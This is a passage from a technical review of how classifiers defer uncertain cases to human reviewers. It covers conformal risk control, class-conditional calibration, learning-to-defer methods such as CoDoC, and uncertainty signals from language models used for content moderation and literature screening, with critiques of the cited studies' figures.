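The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. With 1,000 held-out posts and ε = 0.03, the platform can tolerate up to 29 automatic errors among them. This limit guarantees that automatic errors will make up at most 3% of all posts on average. If the system decides only a tenth of posts, the guarantee permits an error rate of up to 30% among those it decides.

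The method cannot control selective risk directly, because raising the minimum may remove a correct decision but no errors, which increases the error rate. Nor can it control total cost, since every additional referral adds to it. For losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. More recent work relaxes the requirement that the loss never rise with caution. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives a guarantee from the stability of the procedure, roughly how little its choice depends on any single case. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives one for a held-out sample that is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds.

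When a guarantee holds only on average, the error rate for a particular held-out sample can exceed the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is over both the held-out sample and the new case. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though part of the variation between splits comes from measuring the result on only 781 images. A hospital has one held-out sample, so a guarantee that fails with a probability of at most δ is more informative about that sample.

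| Method | What it limits | Among which cases | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Sets that miss the true label | All cases | On average |
| Class-conditional conformal prediction | Sets that miss the true label | Cases of each true class | On average |
| Conformal risk control | A loss that caution never raises | All cases | On average |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure | Errors | Accepted cases | With probability 1 − δ |
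| Learn then Test, for referral | Errors | Accepted cases | With probability 1 − δ |

### Separate thresholds for rare classes

If 200 of 10,000 posts are threats, prediction sets can omit "threat" for all 200 and still contain the correct label for 98% of posts. Class-conditional (or Mondrian) conformal prediction prevents this by calibrating separately for each class. It uses held-out threats to determine when a set includes "threat" and held-out permitted posts to determine when it includes "permitted". The probability that a set contains the correct label is then at least 1 − ε within each class.

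With two classes, this method gives two cut-offs, as cost-based referral does. Suppose the set includes "threat" when the stated threat probability is at least 0.20 and "permitted" when it is at most 0.35. The platform clears posts below 0.20, removes those above 0.35 and refers the rest. These cut-offs depend on how often the platform has chosen to miss each class, whereas cost-based referral derives them from the losses.

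The guarantee applies to posts grouped by their true class, so it does little to limit the error rate among posts grouped by the platform's decision. Suppose developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of threats and permitted posts, so it overstates the chance of a threat. With ε = 0.1, the platform may remove 980 of the 9,800 permitted posts. Even if it also removes all 200 threats, and so meets its target for both classes, 83% of its removals are wrongful.

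Rare classes also have few held-out cases. If 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 contains about two frauds, so every prediction set has to include "fraud". With 30 frauds, the long-run share of frauds whose prediction set includes "fraud" still varies by about five percentage points from sample to sample.

### A benchmark with review costs

The July 2026 benchmark in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, by Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, tests these sets on 15 tabular datasets from domains including credit default, card fraud, hospital readmission, mammography, truck failures, software defects, oil spills and rock bursts in mines. The rarer class makes up 0.17% to 30% of cases. The researchers combined seven types of classifier with three treatments of their probabilities and ten random splits, giving 3,150 runs at ε = 0.1. They assigned a cost of 10 to a missed rare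 case and 1 to a false alarm.

| Method | Containment for the rare class | Cases referred | Average cost per case, reviews free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold set by costs | 80.0% | 0% | 0.340 |
| Ordinary conformal sets | 30.5% | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Class-conditional sets | 92.2% | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Class-conditional sets with a cost rule | 97.7% | 71.9% | 0.021 |

With boosted decision trees, ordinary prediction sets contained the correct label for only 0.8% of truck failures, which make up 1.7% of cases. Class-conditional sets raised this to 89.8%. These percentages are not detection rates, because a set with both labels counts as a success even though a person still has to find the rare case. A system that gave both labels to every case would score 100%.

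The evidence on cost is much weaker. The costs in the table must exclude the cost of reviews, because one method refers 72% of cases at an average cost of 0.021, which leaves at most 0.03 per review. When a review costs 0.5, the benchmark reports an average cost of 0.313 for the class-conditional cost rule and 0.510 for the single threshold, a saving of 39%. But the single threshold refers nothing, so its cost should not depend on the cost of a review, and in the table it was 0.340. Against that figure, the saving is only 8%. Class-conditional sets without the cost rule break even at a review cost of about 0.96 against the 0.510 baseline and 0.51 against the 0.340 baseline.

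The text also claims that isotonic regression reduces referrals for random forests, but in the benchmark's own results, referrals for forest models rose from 26.2% to 41.3%.

Referral remained worthwhile as long as reviewers erred on fewer than 18% of cases. No people took part, and the calculation used the same reviewer error rate for every case, regardless of its difficulty or how long the reviewer had been working. The 18% limit also depends on the assumed costs, so operators would have to recalculate it using their own.

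Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal interpret an empty set as a sign of an unusual input, which is wrong for the score they use. The two probabilities add up to one, so a set is empty only when the probability lies between the two cut-offs. Such an input is ambiguous, which Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish from being novel. Empty sets could detect novel inputs only if the score measured something else, such as distance from the training data.

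### When the held-out sample is out of date

All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the held-out ones. Suppose a platform sets q from last year's posts, with 90% containment. This year, a quarter of posts use coded language, and only half of the sets for those posts contain the true label. Containment falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%. The platform can't detect this drop from the calculation of q, which uses only last year's posts.

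If the operator knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the held-out cases can restore the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital where 95% of patients are adults, but the held-out scans are half from infants and half from adults. Each adult scan should count 1.9 times and each infant scan 0.1 times. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 scans weighted this way are worth about 550 unweighted ones. The method also requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. If the platform rewrites its rule on threats, the old labels may be wrong under the new rule, and reweighting the posts will not correct them.

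When the distribution of cases changes gradually in an unknown way, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest giving more weight to recent cases. They cite a theorem that limits the loss of containment to twice the weighted average distance between the old and new distributions. If that distance is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a 90% guarantee becomes an 80% one. Operators rarely know the distance, so in practice the theorem justifies favouring recent cases but doesn't provide a figure they can rely on. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. If each case gets 1% less weight than the next most recent one, the sample is equivalent to only about 200 cases, however large it is.

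*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the usual assumption that the model stays fixed while the operator uses the held-out data. After retraining the model, the operator has to recompute the thresholds using only held-out cases that were not part of the training.

Reviewers' decisions provide fresh labels only for the posts that the system referred to them. Those posts are harder than average and not exchangeable with the whole stream. To keep its sample current, the platform also has to pay people to label a random selection of the posts that were classified without human review.

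## Learning to defer to a particular reviewer

Learning to defer estimates how likely a particular reviewer is to be right on each case and compares that with the classifier's chance of being right. A threshold on the classifier's confidence doesn't depend on who will review the case, and the cost formulas included reviewers' mistakes only as one average error rate. A reviewer who is excellent on slang and poor on legal threats can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite strengths.

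### Comparing two chances of being right

Suppose that all errors cost the same and reviews are free. Let p(x) be the classifier's chance of being right on input x, which is its top probability if its probabilities are accurate, and let q(x) be the reviewer's chance. The system error is the error rate over all inputs after reviewers have decided the referred cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that it is lowest under the rule

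refer x if q(x) ≥ p(x)

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's chance of being right | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Reviewer's chance of being right | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Decision | Classifier keeps it | Reviewer gets it |

The classifier handles post A, where its confidence is low, and the reviewer handles post B, where the classifier's confidence is high. The expected number of errors on the two posts is 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33. If a platform had time for only one review and chose the post with the lower confidence, it would refer A and keep B, for 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 expected errors. In this case, referring by confidence is worse than not referring at all, which would give 0.40 expected errors.

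A reviewer can outperform even the best possible classifier by using information the classifier doesn't have, such as the conversation before the post. The system still has to predict from the post alone whether that information will help.

If reviews have a cost, the referral rule should include a margin to account for it. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of a referral at α times the reviewer's error plus a fee β. With α = 1, the system should refer a case only if q(x) exceeds p(x) by at least β. It should then refer Post B if the fee is no more than 0.07 times the cost of an error.

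### Training the classifier and the rejector together

The training data consist of an input x, its true label y and the reviewer's decision m. The last two must come from different people. In a chest X-ray example, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, suggest taking y from the consensus of three or more radiologists and m from another radiologist. Developers then look for the classifier and rejector with the lowest average of

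1 if the system keeps the case and the classifier is wrong

1 if the system refers the case and the reviewer is wrong

0 otherwise

As with the abrupt switch in AbstainGNN, standard training cannot minimize this loss directly, because a tiny adjustment to the network usually changes no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to train on a surrogate loss that is smooth enough to minimize and has nearly the same best solution as the original.

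Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no referral with a probability of referral, and used it to weight the classifier's loss against the reviewer's. When Mozannar and Sontag tried a version of this on photographs, the system learned never to refer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so keeping every case gave the lowest training loss.

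Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate treats "refer" as an extra class. With K classes, the network produces K + 1 scores, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. Let s_y be the share of the true label and s_refer the share of the extra class. The loss on a training case is

−ln s_y, if the reviewer was wrong

−ln s_y − ln s_refer, if the reviewer was right

The first term rewards the network for finding the true label, and the second rewards it for referring cases that the reviewer gets right. In use, the system refers a case when "refer" has the largest share. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training would end at

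s_k = P(class k) / (1 + q)

s_refer = q / (1 + q)

Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing p with q. For post A, the top class gets 0.70/1.65 = 0.42 and "refer" gets 0.65/1.65 = 0.39, so the classifier keeps the post. For post B, the shares are 0.46 and 0.49, so the post goes to the reviewer. Researchers call a surrogate consistent if minimizing it gives the best rule, as it does here.

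Developers could also train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compare the two. This method is also consistent, but it trains the classifier partly on cases that the reviewer would have handled. Joint training should therefore help most when data are scarce or the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who was perfect on five of ten classes of photographs and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the joint system was right on 70.1% of test images and the separate models on 62.3%. With the full training set, the joint system's advantage, averaged across a range of such reviewers, was about one percentage point. On tweets, with a reviewer who was less accurate on African-American English, the joint system scored 92.9% and the separate models 92.4%.

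### Estimates above 100%

An operator who pays for reviews needs the value of q as well as the comparison. Since s_refer should equal q/(1 + q), the estimate of q is

q = s_refer / (1 − s_refer)

This estimate exceeds 1 whenever s_refer is above one half, which the softmax function allows. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) measured how often this happens, using a simulated reviewer who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photographs and 20% on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images, although the reviewer's true chance of being right was never above 0.75.

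The system may still refer the right cases, because the share it gives to "refer" can be too large in cases where that share should be the largest anyway. But a hospital could not use the estimate to tell patients how reliable the referred diagnoses are, or to decide whether a review is worth its fee.

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to replace the shared softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no models. One model for each class estimates whether the input belongs to it, and the last estimates whether the reviewer will be right:

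q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_refer))

where z_refer is the last model's raw score. This always lies between 0 and 1. The referral rule is the same as before, and the new loss is also consistent. In the simulation, the expected calibration error of q fell from 7.58%, with the impossible values cut to 1, to 3.01%. Accuracy was similar or better on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer add up to one.

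### Why simple models can be hard to train

Consistency guarantees the best rule only if the network can represent any function. Many medical datasets are small, so developers prefer linear models, which can only separate the classes with a flat boundary (a straight line if each case has two features). Mozannar and Sontag tested linear models on 200 simulated problems. Their joint system beat the separate models by 6.4 percentage points on average when they dropped the first term of the loss on cases the reviewer had got right, but the loss was then no longer consistent. When they kept the term at full or half weight, the joint system did no better than the separate models.

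Mozannar and colleagues proved that adding a linear rejector makes a linear classifier much harder to learn. If some linear classifier labels every training case correctly, a computer can find one quickly. But assuming the widely believed conjecture that NP and RP differ, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear classifier and a linear rejector that together do noticeably better than tossing a coin, even when a pair that makes no errors exists.

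In the proof, the reviewer labels every case negative. The system therefore labels a case positive only if the classifier does and the rejector doesn't send it to the reviewer. With two features, the region where this happens is the overlap of two half-planes. Finding two half-planes whose overlap separates the positive cases from the negative ones is already known to be hard, and an efficient method for learning to defer would solve this problem.

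The theorem concerns the worst case, so particular problems may be manageable. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, which searches for the exact minimum of the training error and can include a limit on referrals. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible system had an error of 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2% and the best earlier surrogate 21.4%. The search takes too long on large datasets, so they also devised a new surrogate, which scored 17.8%. When the reviewer was right, its loss is

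−2 ln(s_y + s_refer)

This loss is zero whenever the probabilities of the true label and "refer" add up to one, whatever the split, so the network can label the case or refer it without penalty. The earlier surrogate is lowest when each probability is exactly one half, so it penalizes a network that refers a case without also learning its label.

Because the classifier is free to ignore referred cases during training, it may be very inaccurate on them, so the hospital cannot safely let it decide everything if the reviewers are unavailable for a day. Mozannar and colleagues offer an adjustable version that also trains the classifier on those cases but loses the theoretical guarantee. They left open whether one surrogate could be consistent and also find an error-free pair when a restricted family of models contains one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning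 to Defer* presents surrogates with both properties.

### Several reviewers and limited time

With several reviewers, the system subtracts each reviewer's fee from their chance of being right and compares the results with the classifier's chance. Suppose the classifier has a 0.80 chance of being right, a junior reviewer 0.86 at a fee of 0.03, and a specialist 0.92 at a fee of 0.10. The net values are 0.80, 0.83 and 0.82, so the junior reviewer should get the case. The surrogate losses can be extended to several reviewers by adding one class for each. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite three papers from 2023 on training with multiple experts.

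When reviewers can take only a fixed share of cases, they should get the ones with the largest estimated advantage, q − p. If they can take 20%, the operator can calculate this advantage on held-out cases and set the threshold at the value that 20% of those cases exceed. Ruggieri and Pugnana report that other researchers have shown such a threshold to be optimal.

Operators often cannot retrain the classifier, for instance because they bought it from a supplier, but they can still fit a referral rule to its output. Madras and colleagues did this with two thresholds on the classifier's score, choosing from 1,000 random combinations the pair that gave the lowest loss for the whole system. Such thresholds cannot account for a reviewer who is unreliable on a particular group, because the score does not identify the group. To represent inconsistent judges, they reversed 30% of a simulated judge's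 decisions on defendants below the average age. This experiment required a jointly trained model, which uses the defendant's details as well as the score. The model referred fewer of the younger defendants and more of the older ones.

Some operators also require similar error rates across groups. Combining a fair classifier with a fair reviewer does not guarantee a fair system. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments with tweets, the classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets differed by 0.226 between African-American English and other tweets. The simulated reviewer's rates differed by only 0.03, yet the system that combined separately trained models had a gap of 0.449. This can happen because the system's errors depend on which cases the classifier decides and which it refers. If it keeps the harmless tweets it wrongly flags in one group but refers those in the other, a careful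 reviewer corrects the mistakes for only one group.

Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, handle several such requirements after training. They first estimate the probability of each class and the reviewer's chance of being right. The second step gives every possible action a score, equal to its expected accuracy minus a penalty for its effect on each requirement, and chooses the highest. For a limit on reviews alone, the rule becomes

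refer x if q(x) − k > p(x)

where k is the price of a review that brings referrals down to the limit. A requirement that groups receive positive labels at similar rates also needs an estimate of how often the reviewer would give a positive label to each kind of case. Being right and saying yes are different things, so this requires another model of the reviewer.

Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule under a review limit can be computationally hard if identical cases must receive identical treatment. Suppose a hospital can review 10% of scans. The reviewer's advantage is 0.20 on one kind of scan, which makes up 8% of the total, and 0.15 on another, which makes up 6%. The hospital cannot refer all scans of both kinds. With many kinds of different sizes, choosing the best combination is the knapsack problem, which is known to be computationally hard. The hospital can avoid this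 problem by randomizing. It refers all scans of the first kind and a random third of the second, with k = 0.15. But two patients with identical scans may then get different treatment, which the hospital might find hard to justify to them.

On data about criminal defendants and about incomes, the method violated the fairness requirements less than the alternatives that Charusaie and Samadi tested.

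### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

The best-known medical application is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed it for existing diagnostic models in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC uses past cases that have a confidence score from the model, a clinical opinion and a known outcome to find the scores at which clinicians were right more often than the model. It refers new cases with those scores to clinicians.

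The evaluation covered screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. For breast cancer, it compared CoDoC with a British screening programme in which two readers examine each mammogram and a further step settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers, and clinicians' workload by 66%. If double reading wrongly recalled 40 of every 1,000 women, a 25% reduction would spare 10 of them the follow-up tests.

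These gains are substantial, but they come from a retrospective study. The researchers applied the rule to old cases and looked up what clinicians had decided at the time. Those clinicians were reading every mammogram, most of them normal, and their accuracy could be different on a selection made by a machine. Google DeepMind (2023) described the work as a "hypothetical medical setting" when announcing it. Only a prospective trial, in which the system determines which scans people read, can measure the effect on their decisions.

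CoDoC also learns about a clinical workflow as a whole. It can learn that double reading outperforms the model at certain scores, but not that one radiologist is better than another at finding small tumours in dense tissue. This makes data collection much easier, since a hospital can pool its records, but it means CoDoC can't choose the radiologist best suited to a case.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 paper that cites CoDoC, describes a system for grading scarring of the liver. The model was better at recognizing early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

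### Do the experiments describe real reviewers?

The main objection to learning to defer is that every training case needs both a reviewer's decision and an independent true label, and few organisations have both in quantity. Researchers have therefore often simulated the reviewer. Madras and colleagues say they did so because real decision data were difficult to obtain and evaluate. Verma and Nalisnick's reviewers were all simulated. Their "dermatologist" for skin lesions was a second neural network that had access to additional patient data and was right 74% of the time.

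Such reviewers may make the task too easy. If a reviewer is perfect on five classes and guesses on five others, a network can learn the sharp boundary between them. The simulated judge in Madras and colleagues' study had to predict whether defendants would reoffend and was told which of them had reoffended violently, so it already had the answer for those defendants. These experiments show that the algorithms can exploit a large difference between reviewer and classifier, but they provide little evidence about how large or predictable the differences are between real people and classifiers.

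Mozannar and colleagues tested their methods on seven datasets, five of which contain real rather than simulated human judgments, including judgments of chest X-rays and predictions about defendants. The combined system was often more accurate than either the people or the classifier alone. But in the X-ray and hate speech datasets, the "reviewer" for each case was picked at random from several annotators. Those results therefore show whether a system can predict where people in general go wrong, but not whether it can learn one person's weaknesses.

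Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with few recorded reviewer decisions has the same limitation. They had 50,000 training photographs without a reviewer's decision and about 5,000 with one. They drew each decision at random from roughly fifty people's answers for that photograph. They used the smaller set to train a model to predict when the reviewer errs, and used its predictions to fill in the missing decisions.

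| Method | System accuracy | Cases the classifier decided | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with filled-in decisions | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Joint training, then adjustment on the smaller set | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Separate models | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The simulated annotator alone was right on 95.2% of the photographs, so the best method improved on full human review by about one percentage point while halving the work. The separate models saved more work but were no more accurate than the annotator. A few thousand decisions from a pool of people can be enough to learn a useful rule for a simple task, but an individual reviewer may have made far fewer on any one type of case. If a radiologist got 36 of 40 similar scans right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 77% to 96%, which is too wide to tell whether the radiologist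 or a classifier at 90% is more accurate.

Madras and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that data from a specific person may be unnecessary, because decision-makers share common tendencies. A deferral rule trained on many reviewers could then work for a new one. This is plausible for errors caused by the material, such as a faint tumour, but less so for differences in training or in how reviewers interpret a content rule. If the content rule is ambiguous, a reviewer's measured "errors" may just be disagreements with the majority.

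Newer research relaxes the assumptions that the record of decisions is complete and that the reviewer never changes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method that handles missing reviewer decisions and controls how work is distributed, and a 2026 method for data whose patterns change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary while the system is learning. It cites earlier work that treats reviewers as members of a population, which suits workplaces with high staff turnover.

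These methods remove an objection to the theory, but an operator still needs evidence about the reviewers. Suppose a reviewer's accuracy on one type of case falls from 97% to 90%, so that the classifier in the first example would now do as well as the reviewer on post B. A statistical check with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 65 such cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Each case also needs a trustworthy label, which may take several other reviewers' time. And if the system has stopped referring a type of case to a reviewer, the operator gets no evidence that the reviewer has improved, the same problem that Saketos and colleagues identified for estimates of a classifier's accuracy. The operator can avoid this only by continuing to send the reviewer some cases that the rule would withhold.

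## Referral when the classifier is a language model

A platform can classify posts without training a classifier. It writes its rule in ordinary language, puts the rule and a post into a prompt, and asks a language model whether the post breaks the rule. When the rule changes, the platform can edit the text and apply the new version the same day.

This speed makes referral harder. Developers who train a classifier can hold out some of their labelled examples to check its confidence scores, but a platform that has just rewritten its rule has no examples labelled under the new wording. A language model's probabilities also have a different meaning. They describe how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, so the platform has to test whether they also track the chance of a moderation error.

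### Signals from a prompted model

Developers often have the model answer with a single digit, such as 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation, and read the probability of each digit. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "1", 0.25 to "0" and 0.15 to tokens that are not valid answers. Rescaling the two valid answers to add up to one gives 0.71 and 0.29, and the platform can then use the top probability, margin or entropy as it would with any other classifier. This only works if the provider discloses token probabilities. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of each digit depends on that text, so three sentences in favour of removal can push the probability of "1" close to one even if they are based on a misreading of the post.

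The platform can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Any model can do this, but the answers tend to fall on a few round numbers. If 3,000 posts a day get a confidence of 90 and reviewers have time for only 2,000 of them, the platform cannot use the number to choose which 2,000 to send them. *LLM Performance Predictors*, the moderation study that separates missing evidence from gaps in the policy, cites a comparison in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated confidence but needed a calibrated threshold.

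Another approach is to ask the same model several times, or to ask several models, and refer the posts on which the answers differ. This multiplies the computation needed for each decision, and a model may repeat its mistake. In Derner's robot experiments, ten answers from the same model were usually unanimous.

Finally, the model can explain why a classification is uncertain. Developers can add "inconclusive" to the permitted answers or search the model's explanation for words such as "unclear" and "borderline". The platform may be able to use the stated reason to decide what to do next, such as fetch a missing transcript or rewrite the rule.

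### Predicting a moderator's errors

*LLM Performance Predictors*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at the company Zefr and two Israeli universities, combines these signals. The researchers gave language models four possible answers: no, yes, inconclusive because of the evidence, and inconclusive because of the definition. From each response they computed the top probability, margin, entropy and similar quantities, once for the five most likely tokens and once for just the valid answers. They added the model's stated confidence and a marker for each kind of inconclusive answer. They also tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but left them out of the results because reasoning made the models more confident and worse calibrated.

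A second, much simpler model, a ridge regression, then estimates whether the language model's answer is right. It computes a weighted sum of the signals and is trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps because many of the signals, such as entropy and top probability, carry nearly the same information. A calibration step turns the sum into a probability, and the platform refers the post if that probability is below a threshold.

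The researchers tested the method on two datasets. One contains 1,680 English texts with labels for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each text-category pair counted as a separate case. The other has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, which the models checked for three kinds of content: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and material for children. The regression had about 3,500 training cases for the texts and 800 for the videos.

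The table compares the regression with single signals taken from the token probabilities. AUROC again measures how well a score ranks correct answers above errors.

| Language model and data | AUROC, best single signal | AUROC, combined | Referred, cheapest single signal | Referred, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, texts | 83.6% | 93.5% | 37% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, texts | 82.2% | 87.6% | 35% | 25% |
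| GPT-4.1 mini, texts | 91.1% | 91.7% | 29% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, texts | 90.5% | 90.6% | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, videos | 84.0% | 88.7% | 36% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, videos | 85.0% | 84.4% | 24% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, videos | 75.2% | 68.3% | 30% | 7% |

Combining the signals helped a lot when token probabilities alone ranked the answers poorly, as with GPT-4o mini on texts. For GPT-4o on texts, it barely changed the ranking. Referrals still fell by nearly half, but this must be mainly because the threshold was different, and an operator could also change the threshold for the single signal. On videos, the regression ranked Gemini's answers worse than entropy did.

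The study also reports F1 scores, including 94.1% for GPT-4o mini on texts. These scores measure how well the regression predicts whether an answer is right, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of moderation. But together with the number of referrals, they determine how many errors reached reviewers. The test set for GPT-4o mini had about 900 cases, and the researchers fixed the number of errors at 150.

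| GPT-4o mini on texts | No referral | Margin alone | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors among them | 0 | 117 | 105 |
| Errors that remain | 150 | 33 | 45 |
| Published cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
| Cost of errors and reviews, where one error costs 1 and one review 0.64 | 150 | 245 | 140 |

The regression found nearly as many errors as the margin with fewer than half the reviews, though it missed 12 more. If reviewers correct every error they receive, the share of wrong decisions falls from 16.7% to 5.0%.

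The published costs make the gain look much larger than it is, because the study's formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the missed errors, then also subtracts the cost of a missed error. Without that subtraction, the combined signals save 7% compared with referring nothing, rather than the 70% implied by the published figures. For GPT-4.1 mini, 123 of 212 referred cases were errors, and the corrected total cost would be 163, more than the 150 for trusting every answer.

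The reason is that a review is assumed to cost 64% as much as an error. With perfect reviewers, referral saves money only if more than 64% of the referred cases are errors. The share was 71% for GPT-4o mini and 58% for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers estimated the cost of an error from the customers the company would lose, so their estimate leaves out the harm to anyone who sees the post. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the total costs for GPT-4o mini would be 150 without referral, 66 with the margin and 60 with the combined signals. Referral would then be clearly worthwhile, and the margin alone would do nearly as well as the combined signals.

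The test sets may also make the method look better than it is. To balance the data, the researchers removed many correct answers, including some whose signals closely resembled those of errors. The order of their description suggests that they did this before setting the test cases aside. If so, reviewers on a real platform would receive more correct answers than the table shows.

### Missing evidence and an unclear policy

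The researchers removed each group of signals in turn and retrained the regression. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised costs the most. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, and removing the markers for inconclusive answers visibly affected costs for two of the Gemini models. These costs come from the same faulty formula, so the order of the signals' importance is more informative than the sizes of the effects.

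An inconclusive answer also predicts an error almost by definition, because the study counts an answer as correct if it matches the reference label. If all the reference labels are yes or no, "inconclusive" can never match, and the regression is credited with predicting an error that was already evident from the model's answer. Such answers were less than 5% of the data, but with 150 errors in 900 cases, they could still be a noticeable share of the errors found.

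The more original proposal treats the two kinds of inconclusive answer differently. A post with insufficient evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while a post that the definition doesn't cover leads to a change in the guidelines or to further training. For example, a senior reviewer may be able to tell from the rest of a video whether a blurred object is a weapon. But if the guidelines don't say whether a toy weapon counts, senior reviewers have to rule on each video separately, and their rulings don't settle how to classify the next one.

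The experiments measure only whether these answers help to predict errors. Testing whether the stated reasons are right would require people to diagnose the same posts. A model that reports missing evidence when the real problem is a gap in the policy would send posts to reviewers indefinitely while the policy stays unchanged.

### Borderline papers in literature reviews

Screening papers for a systematic review resembles moderation. Researchers write criteria for which studies to include, then decide from each title and abstract whether to keep the paper. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined where people and language models disagreed in six software engineering reviews, covering just over 1,000 papers.

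The models often applied terms more narrowly than the people did. One model did not classify security audits or user interface design as software development tasks. Another excluded a study at Volvo Trucks from a search for research in the software industry, although the researcher included any company that develops software. In 12 of the 19 disagreements about the boundary of a term, the people kept the paper and the models excluded it. The other 7 were the reverse.

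The models did not generally read narrowly, however. In the 108 disagreements, they kept 59 papers that people excluded and excluded 49 that people kept. In the search for industrial research, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any remark about relevance to industry as evidence of an industrial study. Keeping every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini accepted would have left 228 papers, when the researcher wanted 33.

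Mäntylä and colleagues recommend that people check the papers that models disagree on, since at least one model must be wrong about each of them. They also suggest asking models for probabilities and starting with the papers rated near 0.5, though they note that models rarely give 0.5 and more often give 0.3 or 0.7. They did not test how many errors either method would find. Checking disagreements would miss some of the errors in their own examples. In a review of artificial intelligence used for testing software, two models both accepted papers about testing artificial intelligence. Clearer criteria might prevent some errors of this kind, but the criteria for that review already stated the difference between the two topics.

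*Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, August 2026) tested whether a separate classifier could help a language model with doubtful papers, using 6,932 records from eight reviews of drugs. The classifier used each abstract's text and its similarity to other papers, and marked a paper as uncertain if the probabilities of keeping and excluding it differed by less than 0.15. GPT-5.4 mini then screened the papers, in some conditions with the classifier's assessment added to the prompt.

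The classifier flagged 14.5% of papers, and people who checked only those would have seen 21.1% of the relevant ones. Adding the assessment to the prompt for flagged papers alone did not significantly change any measure. Adding it for every paper raised F1 by 0.011 and let a reviewer skip another 5% of all papers while still finding 95% of the relevant ones. The second result had a p-value of 0.039, which is weak support in a study that compared four conditions on several measures.

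In another condition, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha tested whether the model could identify its own doubtful cases. If it reported low or medium confidence, or used a word such as "borderline", they showed it the classifier's assessment and asked it to reconsider. They did this for 22.2% of papers. The model never changed a decision, and they conclude that it cannot tell which of its own cases are doubtful.

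The published results do not fit this account. If no decision had changed, the scores should have matched those of ordinary screening, but they differ in all eight reviews. For urinary incontinence, precision (the share of accepted papers that were relevant) rose from 0.230 to 0.278 and recall (the share of relevant papers accepted) fell from 0.845 to 0.809. Either the first answers differed between the two conditions or some decisions changed. The average number of tokens per paper also stayed at about 323, although more than a fifth of papers should have needed a second prompt.

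Even a correct result would show little about borderline cases under a written policy, because the prompt did not include one. The "screening criteria" in the prompt were only the name of the drug class, the number of records and the number included, so a person with the same prompt would not have known which papers were borderline either. For ACE inhibitors, the model accepted so many papers that only 2.5% of them were relevant, compared with 1.6% of all the records.

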